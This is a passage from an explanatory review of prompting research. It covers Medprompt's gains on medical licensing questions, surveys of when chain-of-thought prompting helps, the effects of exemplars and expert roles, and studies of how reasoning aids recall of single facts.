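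| Prompt | MedQA accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 | |
| Five random exemplars | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| The same, with GPT-4's own reasoning | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| The five most similar exemplars instead | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| Five shuffled runs and a vote | 90.2 | +1.8 |

The ablation's zero-shot score is 2.8 points higher than in March, and its score with random exemplars is 2.5 points higher. A newer model would explain both increases. Medprompt scores 8.5 points above the ablation's zero-shot baseline and 6.3 points above its random-exemplar baseline. The gain over random exemplars is 8.8 points only when measured against the March score.

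In the text of the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues credit few-shot prompting and the shuffled vote with 2.2 points each, though the vote adds only 1.8 in the scores above. They also warn that the gains depend on the order in which they added the parts. Averaging each part's gain over every possible order (its Shapley value) would be fairer but requires many more test runs. Sampling error also makes the smaller gains uncertain. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of a difference between two prompts is about 1.3 points if the scores are independent, which is more than the gain from choosing similar exemplars.

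### GPT-4's reasoning against the experts'

Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, was prompted with exemplars whose reasoning clinicians had written. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with those exemplars and with exemplars containing reasoning GPT-4 had generated. Both prompts used five fixed exemplars, without voting among multiple answers. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' reasoning and 86.9% with its own.

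One exemplar is a question about which muscle could help correct a rib problem in a marathon runner. The expert explains in one sentence that, of the four options, only the pectoralis minor attaches to the ribs in question. GPT-4 first writes that the main muscle involved isn't among the options, then explains how the pectoralis minor could help. Nori and colleagues suggest that such longer, more detailed explanations may suit the model better, or that the experts' explanations may contain assumptions that don't hold for other questions.

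The 83.8% is also almost the same as the 83.9% that GPT-4 scored in the ablation with random exemplars and no reasoning. The two prompts used different exemplars, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the experts' reasoning added little or nothing. The 3.4-point gain from CoT in the ablation seems to depend on GPT-4 writing the reasoning itself.

### Why reasoning might help with patients but not school biology

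Adding reasoning to the exemplars raised GPT-4's score by 3.4 points on the medical licensing questions but lowered it by 7.1 points on AGIEval's biology questions. This may be because clinical cases have more steps, though that is conjecture and the evidence is mixed. Once GPT-4 has written "ALS", it can use the name to recall the gene, just as writing "Louis XIII" helps it recall a birth date. A school biology question may have no useful intermediate step to write down.

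*MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, gives it some support. Reasoning models improved on their base versions more on questions that need several steps than on questions about medical understanding. In one of the benchmark's multiple-choice formats, the gains were 9.9 and 3.5 points, respectively.

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, found the opposite with CoT prompting. They sorted the questions in 11 medical benchmarks into knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy, using a trained classifier that agreed with expert labels 81% of the time. CoT raised the accuracy of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from 48.4% to 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions, but only from 36.0% to 40.7% on reasoning-heavy ones.

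Nori and colleagues' March study also found no benefit for GPT-4 from a two-call "think step by step" prompt, even on clinical cases. The study used official sample questions from the US medical licensing exam.

The difference could instead come from who wrote the exemplars. Human experts wrote the biology explanations in AGIEval, and experts' explanations didn't seem to help on MedQA. But GPT-4 drafted the explanations in C-EVAL, with human corrections, and reasoning still lowered its average there. Perhaps GPT-4 needs both a case to work through and exemplars that reason the way it does. Running AGIEval's biology questions with explanations that GPT-4 wrote and checked, as in Medprompt, would help settle this. Other differences between the tests, such as the language and the version of GPT-4, could also be the cause.

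### What the held-out questions rule out

Someone who tries many prompts on the same questions will probably find one that scores too high because it happens to suit those questions, even though the model never changed. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each of their nine medical datasets and didn't look at it until they had settled on Medprompt.

GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the untouched questions and 90.6% on the rest, and did better on the untouched part in six of the nine datasets. If the team had fitted the prompt to the questions they were working with, the untouched score should have been lower. Medprompt also carried over to other subjects. On eight more datasets, in fields from electrical engineering to nursing, it beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.3 points, against 7.1 on the medical ones. (GPT-4 with Medprompt also scored 89.1% on the full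 MMLU benchmark, according to Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*; see "Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU: two models, two prompts".)

The split can't show whether GPT-4 saw the questions in training. MedQA's questions were freely available online years before GPT-4's release. If they were in its training data, the untouched 20% probably was too, and memorisation would raise both scores equally.

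In the March study, the team tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the first half of a question and checking whether it could reproduce the second half almost word for word. It could do this for some questions in the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, but for none of the official licensing questions they tested. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a match is good evidence of memorisation but that the lack of one proves little. A model could have memorised which answer goes with a case without being able to reproduce the text of the case.

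The sequel provides better evidence, from a test that Nori and colleagues built using 275 questions in Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024. OpenAI had released the GPT-4 Turbo model that they list three months earlier, so the questions can't have been in its training data and memorisation can't explain any gain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% with five exemplars and 92.7% with Medprompt, a difference of 15 questions. With so few questions, though, the size of the 5.4-point gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the scores are independent.

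### What the gain costs

Medprompt requires a large set of solved questions and many more calls to the model. The table's figure is based on one preparation call for each of MedQA's training questions. The real number of calls was probably higher, because the team also shuffled the answer options during preparation and generated reasoning for each version.

| | Zero-shot | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
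| Solved questions required | 0 | 10,178 |
| GPT-4 calls to prepare | 0 | 10,178 |
| GPT-4 calls to answer the test | 1,273 | 6,365 |
| **Total calls** | **1,273** | **16,543** |

Medprompt makes 13 times as many calls as zero-shot prompting, and each is longer. A zero-shot call in the March study produced one letter, while a Medprompt call to answer a test question includes five worked exemplars and produces a full chain of thought. According to Microsoft, answering the test questions with GPT-4 Turbo cost roughly $200 with Medprompt and $5 zero-shot.

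Using 20 exemplars and 11 runs per question raised the score only slightly, from 90.2% to 90.6%, a gain of about five questions. Medprompt still used few model calls by the standards of the time. Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 per question and scored 86.5%.

Nori and colleagues got some of the same improvement without the engineered prompt by using GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. With five exemplars and no written reasoning, it scored 86.1%, 4.7 points more than the released model with the same prompt. The released model's score of 81.4% therefore understated how much medicine GPT-4 had learned.

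### o1-preview: a reasoning model with a plain prompt

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori and colleagues tested whether such a model still needs an engineered prompt. In their main results, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA and outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of nine tests. The exception was MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, on which o1-preview scored 93.6% and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 95.8%.

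The paper labels these o1-preview scores "0 shot", but the 96.0% seems to come from a vote over 15 runs. Microsoft reports 94.9% on MedQA for the plain prompt and a 1.1-point gain from the vote. The table below uses Microsoft's figures, with accuracy in per cent. The exemplars show only questions and answers, because o1-preview does its own reasoning.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt | Five random exemplars | Five similar exemplars | Vote over 15 runs |
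|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Japanese exam | 92.7 | 95.6 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 94.3 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| US licensing exam, sample | – | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | – | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 93.1 |

Even with the plain prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on all four tests with scores for both, though only by 0.3 points on the MMLU subjects. Training had given o1-preview much of the benefit that GPT-4 got from the engineered prompt.

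On MedQA, exemplars lowered o1-preview's accuracy, and similar exemplars lowered it more than random ones. The 2.2-point loss is about 28 questions. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. Among the other tests, exemplars slightly raised scores on the Japanese exam and slightly lowered them on the US ones. Microsoft reports that similar exemplars lowered the average across all of its medical benchmarks from 94.2% to 93.7%.

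Voting still helped on every test. Telling o1-preview to take its time also seemed to help a little. It scored 95.1% on MedQA with that instruction and 94.3% when told to hurry.

### Newer tests of exemplars on medical questions

Choosing exemplars by similarity hasn't reliably helped other models either. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) tests Medprompt on several clinical tasks, with similar exemplars and with random ones. Neither version helped consistently. On differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), the version with similar exemplars lowered ChatGPT-4o's score from 71.1% to 56.0%.

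Thapa and colleagues tried a simpler version with Llama 3.1 8B, giving it the two most similar solved questions with their reasoning. The model scored between 51.1% and 52.8%, depending on which of three collections the examples came from. It scored 51.6% with a CoT prompt without examples and 44.4% when answering directly. Prompting this model to reason helped far more than giving it similar examples. Taking a vote over 64 direct answers added only 1.6 points.

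A test from 2026 shows how badly exemplars can go wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tried ten prompts on MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, using 4,183 MedMCQA questions. Four of the ten make up a four-prompt comparison:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers that were "A" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.6 | 45.9 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 41.9 | 52.3 |
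| Few-shot | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| Few-shot CoT | 40.8 | 68.4 |

With three exemplars, the model chose "A" 76% of the time, though it was the right answer to only 32.2% of the questions. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore probably came from a bias toward the first option rather than from mistakes about medicine. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the written output and used the letter the model gave the highest probability, accuracy was 51.8%, higher than with any of the prompts.

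The losses from CoT are harder to trust. The team cut off every response at 256 tokens, and in their example of CoT failing, the model reaches that limit while still discussing the second of four options. A model of this size is also a poor proxy for GPT-4. In the March study, exemplars raised GPT-4's score on the same MedMCQA questions from 69.5% to 72.4%.

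## A survey of 110 papers and 14 models: where step-by-step answers help

Adding written reasoning raised GPT-4's score on clinical cases and lowered it on school biology. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues looked for a broader pattern by collecting results from 110 papers and testing 14 models on 20 datasets. Both sets of results show large gains from chain-of-thought prompting in mathematics and formal logic and small gains almost everywhere else.

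### 1,218 comparisons from other papers

The survey started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. It included only those that compared CoT with direct answering on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons.

| Type of task | Mean gain from CoT (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph) | 14.2 |
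| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

In the last row, the average score was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this as a win for CoT, because writing out reasoning takes more computation. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers from several prompts.

A few tasks outside the top three categories also had large gains, but many of these involve hidden calculation or logic. In one, the model has to work out where a walker ends up after a series of moves, which mostly takes counting. In another, it has to make moral judgements about two separate scenarios at once and combine the answers.

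The survey is weaker evidence about closed-book questions because its encyclopedic knowledge category consists mostly of open-book tasks. Also, when a paper tried several prompts, the team compared the best CoT result with the best direct one, so the two prompts could differ in their exemplars as well as in reasoning.

### GPT-4o's scores

The team's own tests offer a cleaner comparison. Each model answered the questions in every dataset zero-shot, once with an instruction to reason first (CoT) and once with an instruction to answer immediately (direct). The team also checked where in the response the answer appeared. On MMLU, GPT-4o's answer began an average of 19 characters in with the direct prompt and 461 with CoT.

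This check is useful because a model may not reason before answering, even when prompted to. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when told "Let's think step by step", sometimes gave no reasoning or gave it after its answer.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent on ten of the datasets. Sprague and colleagues class the first four as knowledge.

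| Dataset | Content | Direct | CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 98.1 | 98.9 | +0.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 95.3 | 96.0 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | Many school and professional subjects | 83.4 | 87.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 55.0 | 72.1 | +17.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 87.3 | 86.5 | −0.8 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 |
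| MuSiQue | Questions that combine facts | 70.1 | 73.5 | +3.4 |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries | 70.8 | 87.6 | +16.8 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 58.8 | 95.8 | +37.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 35.2 | 73.3 | +38.1 |

CoT raised GPT-4o's score on the four knowledge datasets by an average of 5.7 points. Three quarters of that gain comes from MMLU Pro, which contains a lot of mathematics, so the average may overstate how much reasoning helps with knowledge.

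Some of the other models' gains come from direct answers that the scoring program couldn't read. On ARC Challenge, GPT-4o mini rose from 82.6% to 93.3% with CoT, but the program failed to extract 10.0% of its direct answers and none of its CoT answers. If those unread answers were counted as wrong but were right as often as the rest, the direct score would have been about 91.8% with every answer read, and the gain only 1.5 points. This problem barely affects GPT-4o's knowledge scores, because the program missed at most 0.7% of its direct answers on those four datasets.

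### The equals-sign test

To find out how much of the gain on MMLU came from mathematics, Sprague and colleagues split the questions into two groups. A question went into the first group if its text or the model's response contained "=", and into the second if neither did. The overall gain is then a weighted average:

$$\Delta = f\,\Delta_{\text{with}} + (1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{without}}$$

where $f$ is the share of questions with an equals sign and each $\Delta$ is a gain from CoT in points. The paper gives $f$ and the two products on the right, so dividing gives the gain within each group. For GPT-4o it works out like this:

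| | MMLU | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with "=" | 10.3% | 44.1% |
| Gain on questions with "=" | 23 points | 39 points |
| Gain on the rest | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Share of the total gain from questions with "=" | 57.6% | 96.7% |

The paper's headline figure is that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign, but that is for a model near the top of the range. The median share across the 14 models is about 62% on MMLU and 89% on MMLU Pro.

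So GPT-4o does gain a little on MMLU questions without equations. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and a 2-point gain on nine tenths of them is several times its standard error. Some of the gain could come from MMLU's paired moral scenarios.

An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics. A model can do arithmetic in words ("twelve plus four is sixteen"), and an explanation can contain an equals sign without including any important calculation. The marker also depends on the model's response, so the set of "mathematical" questions differs between models and can't be identified before running the test. The team noticed the equals sign through a classifier that used all the words in the question and response, but the full classifier was no more accurate than the equals sign alone.

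### Why calculation benefits

Another experiment separated planning from execution. The models first wrote a short Python program that set out how to solve a GSM8K problem, then either answered immediately or worked through the program step by step.

With few-shot prompts, GPT-4o mini scored 32.8% when answering directly and 39.3% when it wrote a program and then answered immediately. When it also worked through the program's steps, it scored 92.0%, close to the 94.2% it got with ordinary CoT, so most of the benefit came from writing down intermediate results rather than from planning. On a version of the problems with larger numbers, running the model's programs in a Python interpreter gave 70.4% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for CoT.

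This would explain why CoT helps so little with many factual questions. If a question asks for one stored fact, it has no intermediate results to track.

### Which smaller gains are real

Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning could be due to chance. They compared results on 13 such datasets for each of 14 models, making 182 comparisons. For each comparison, they used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the set of questions at random and checks how often CoT still scores higher.

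At the usual 5% threshold, about nine of 182 comparisons would pass by luck even if CoT did nothing. The team therefore divided the threshold by the number of comparisons (a Bonferroni correction):

$$\frac{0.05}{182} \approx 0.00027$$

Of the 182 comparisons, 59 passed the threshold. Of those, 26 were on MMLU or MMLU Pro, ten were on StrategyQA, six were on MuSR, and the rest were spread across other benchmarks. The threshold is strict, so a comparison that failed could still reflect a small real gain.

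MuSR's stories contain the facts needed to answer the questions, and the model has to combine clues about motive, means and opportunity. Gains on MuSR are therefore not evidence about recall. StrategyQA is closer to the subject here, but neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini was among the models that gained on it. At least one of those gains, Gemma 2 9B's 7.3 points, may also be a scoring problem, because the program couldn't read 11.7% of that model's direct answers.

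The result on MuSiQue is more surprising, given how much written steps help with two-hop questions. Average accuracy across the 14 models fell from 63.5% to 62.4% with CoT. One likely reason is that the prompts included passages with the facts. With those passages, GPT-4o scored 70.1% answering directly, while GPT-5.1, a much newer model, scored 53.9% on MuSiQue without them. The prompts for MoreHopQA's plain two-hop questions also included passages, and CoT barely helped GPT-4 Turbo on those questions.

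Memorisation could also hide some of the benefit, because a model that had seen a question and its answer in training could answer without working anything out. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the pattern also appears in small models and on recent datasets.

The GPQA results can't show whether step-by-step answers help, because all 14 models scored between 18% and 28% under both prompts, about what guessing among four options would give.

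### The same questions with exemplars

An appendix repeats many of the tests with exemplars on ten of the models. GPT-4o isn't one of them, but GPT-4o mini is, and combining the two sets of results gives a four-prompt comparison (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 42.6 | 62.3 | 45.0 | 63.0 |
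| CommonsenseQA | 83.9 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| StrategyQA | 84.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 83.0 |
| GSM8K | 31.8 | 94.1 | 32.8 | 94.2 |

Exemplars raised scores in every row, with or without reasoning, but by at most 3.0 points. On StrategyQA, plain few-shot prompting scored highest and zero-shot CoT lowest, the same order as on AGIEval's knowledge subjects.

Exemplars also made little difference to how much CoT helped. Across the ten models, CoT added an average of 3.3 points on MMLU without exemplars and 2.5 with them. The main exception was a MuSR task about assigning people to teams, where CoT lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 6.4 points without an exemplar and raised it by 35.6 with one. Sprague and colleagues think the final step was hard to follow from the instructions alone and that the example made it clearer.

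### The wording of the cue

"Let's think step by step" is one of many ways to ask for reasoning. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 wordings in 2022 and found that the ones encouraging reasoning improved accuracy. Sprague and colleagues tried four common wordings on Llama 3.1 8B and found little difference between them on average.

*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of ten zero-shot prompts on GPT-4 and five other models, run in early 2023. The tests used 198 multiple-choice questions, 33 from each of six datasets on everyday knowledge, science and medicine. The score was Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement with the correct answers after allowing for chance. Zero means no better than guessing, and one means every answer is right. An earlier version of the study, *An automatically discovered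 chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues, 2023), also gives plain accuracy averaged over all six models.

| Prompt | GPT-4, alpha (95% interval) | Six models, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 0.71 (0.64–0.79) | 64 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 64 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way", to be sure of the answer | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) | 68 |
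| Answer, criticise the answer, then reconsider | 0.76 (0.69–0.84) | 64 |
| Write a dialogue between a professor and a student | 0.74 (0.66–0.81) | 64 |

The third prompt came from an automated search for better wordings. GPT-4's accuracy was roughly 9 points higher with it than with the bare question, a difference of about 17 questions. The intervals overlap slightly, and because this prompt was the best of nine reasoning prompts tested on so few questions, part of its lead is probably luck. But all nine scored higher than the bare question, so GPT-4 probably benefited from some kind of reasoning prompt here.

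That doesn't necessarily contradict the weaker results on knowledge questions elsewhere. StrategyQA and one of the science datasets require several steps of reasoning, and the US medical questions mostly describe patients. The study doesn't report GPT-4's score for each prompt on each dataset, so we can't tell which questions produced the gain.

### Expert roles

A prompt can also give the model a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician". *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined roles with zero-shot CoT on 20 models. The table gives some of its accuracy results, in per cent, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with roles from a fixed list of eight.

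| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Zero-shot CoT | Zero-shot CoT with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1, TriviaQA | 86.2 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1, StrategyQA | 83.1 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, OpenBookQA | 96.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenBookQA | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |

On TriviaQA and StrategyQA, adding the role to zero-shot CoT raised scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points. These gains are probably overstated, because the team tried three positions for the role and reported the best one for each model and dataset. They also ran no paired significance tests. They class TriviaQA as reading comprehension, so its scores may not be closed-book.

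The scores on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, are erratic enough to suggest a problem with answer extraction. Gemma 3 12B fell from 85.4% to 32.8% when asked to think step by step, and GPT-4o mini fell from 92.6% to 80.2%. The scoring program looked for the first text that matched the answer format, so it could have extracted the wrong answer from long explanations, as it may have on E-EVAL.

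An unsuitable role can make a model much less accurate. GPT-4o mini scored 80.6% on TriviaQA with its best role and 70.7% as a comedian. But there is less reason now to expect a suitable role to help much. Lennart Meincke, who co-wrote a Wharton business school study of expert roles, says in Penn Today that a persona "matters less today" than people assumed when language models first came out.

### What newer models no longer need

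Khan and colleagues' arithmetic results help explain why CoT prompts have lost value. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's zero-shot score from 88.6% to only 89.1%. Yet in Sprague and colleagues' tests, a model from the same family scored only 58.8% on GSM8K when it had to answer immediately, and 95.8% with reasoning.

The most likely explanation is that Khan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt didn't forbid reasoning, and GPT-4o worked through the problems without being asked. The CoT cue was redundant, but the reasoning still helped a great deal. A study that finds no benefit from a CoT prompt therefore doesn't show that reasoning is useless, unless it also checked that the model answered without reasoning when the prompt was absent.

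Exemplars have lost value for a similar reason. Kojima and colleagues found early on that multiple-choice exemplars about everyday knowledge substantially improved a model's results on multiple-choice algebra, but helped much less on word problems with numerical answers. This suggests that much of what exemplars convey is format.

Cheng and colleagues tested recent open models on two mathematics benchmarks, using corrected answer extraction. They chose exemplars by similarity, variety, complexity and other criteria, but almost no method beat zero-shot CoT by more than a trivial margin. Exemplars written by stronger models did somewhat better than ordinary ones, but seldom better than no exemplars. Replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX" usually made little difference, so the models can't have relied much on their content.

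The exemplars still changed individual answers. Llama 3.1 8B made 182 mistakes on GSM8K with eight exemplars and 183 with none, but only 91 of the mistakes were on the same questions. With exemplars, it corrected 92 answers and made 91 new mistakes, so its accuracy barely changed. Corrections and new mistakes also partly cancelled out in the mental health tests.

Exemplars can still matter outside mathematics. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models with different numbers of exemplars. GPT-4o mini did best with eight, though the gain was modest, and two of the Llama models did best with none. Two exemplars raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 by 0.34 and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27. A default of three to five exemplars would suit some of these models badly.

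A CoT prompt may even reduce a reasoning model's performance. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that the prompt's style and format may constrain a model that already reasons well by itself. Exemplars lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA.

Sprague and colleagues studied step-by-step reasoning that ordinary models produce when prompted. Their survey excluded models fine-tuned to reason this way, so their results can't be applied to those models. Among ordinary models, the difference in CoT's effect on knowledge and calculation questions has held up in at least one newer setting. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) tested models that can read images and found that CoT lowered scores by an average of 3.3% on questions that need outside knowledge about a picture.

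## Recalling a single fact: what reasoning adds

Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 report that reasoning helps models answer even questions as simple as where a band played its first concert, although a question about a single fact has no intermediate answer to write down. The reported gains are much larger than the small ones chain-of-thought prompting gave GPT-4 on the knowledge exams and GPT-4o on MMLU questions without an equals sign.

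### Stored facts and facts a model can produce

A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark that separates these two cases. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

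| Test | What the model receives (shortened) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact stored? | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Is the fact stored? | The same passage, ending with a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
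| Reversed question | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |

The direct and reversed questions each come in two wordings, and all four also have a multiple-choice version. Each model answers every question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable answers to question $q$ that are right, then

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one of the two passage tests}$$

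$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four open questions}$$

The model always takes the passage tests without reasoning, so that it can't work out an answer it hasn't stored. It answers the other questions both with and without reasoning.

The table shows results for six of the 13 models, in per cent. The last column covers only stored facts that the model didn't know without reasoning, and gives the share that it knew with reasoning. It is calculated from the paper's figures for each type of fact.

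| Model | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 21 |

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 store 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they fail to produce 25 to 33% of them (26 to 34% elsewhere in the paper). In models trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they can't produce without it.

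The definitions make the gap between stored and known facts look wide. A fact counts as stored after one success in two tries, but as known only after four successes in four tries, including the reversed questions. GPT-5 could produce 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but only about 65% both ways. A benchmark that asked only direct questions would find fewer failures. The wording of the questions mattered much less, with no statistically significant difference in any of 104 comparisons between formal and conversational versions.

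### GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt

GPT-4.1 is the closest of the 13 models to GPT-4. To make it reason, the test added "Think step by step" and asked for the answer at the end. The test used no exemplars, so it compares zero-shot prompting with zero-shot CoT.

GPT-4.1 knew 66.1% of the facts when answering directly, and 76.7% when facts it knew only with CoT are included. That 10.6-point gain is far larger than any gain CoT gave GPT-4 on the knowledge exams. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the 76.7% also counts any facts that GPT-4.1 knew directly but lost with CoT. The paper describes this overestimate as slight.

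CoT also recovered a smaller share of the missing facts in GPT-4.1 (34%) than reasoning did in GPT-5 (64%), though the two models stored about the same number of facts.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Reasoning helps most with the facts a model is least able to recall directly. The study compared facts from the least-visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without reasoning it could produce only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

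Reversed questions show a similar pattern. Reasoning raised GPT-5's results by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. When models had options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models, so a model can recognise an answer that it can't produce unaided.

### pass@k: one right answer in many tries

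None of this explains why reasoning should help when there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, where reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the stored knowledge. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of template questions such as who wrote a certain book. It answered every question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off.

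Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. Suppose 5 of 100 answers to a question are right. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@100 is 100%. A high pass@k means that the model can reach the answer, but someone who asks once will usually still get a wrong one. Lucky guesses also count, and they become more likely as $k$ grows.

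Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, often by more at higher values of $k$. The weakest model, Qwen3 32B, gained the most. Splitting a question into parts can't account for most of the benefit, because about 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the more complex questions gained more, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

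### Filler and related facts

The extra tokens might help just by adding computation, as filler did on two-hop questions. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer, in per cent.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
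| None (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The scores in the last row exclude 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, filler seems to provide most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. With reasoning off, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, after either its own reasoning or the filler.

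Writing "Let me think." only once helped less, so the benefit doesn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash often listed facts related to the question before it answered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model as context with reasoning switched off. Pass@k was considerably higher with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. When the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all, the remaining facts still helped, though less.

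In one example, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off and named the wrong man. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order. When it was given the list of earlier kings and reasoning was turned off again, it named the tenth correctly. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and attribute most of the gain from reasoning to it. Their conclusion is based on pass@k over many samples. For a single answer, the filler result suggests that extra computation matters more than priming.

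### False facts inside the reasoning

A model that recalls its own cues can recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning, then compared reasoning with only true facts to reasoning with at least one false fact.

| Dataset | Right answers when all facts were true (%) | Right answers with a false fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
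| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
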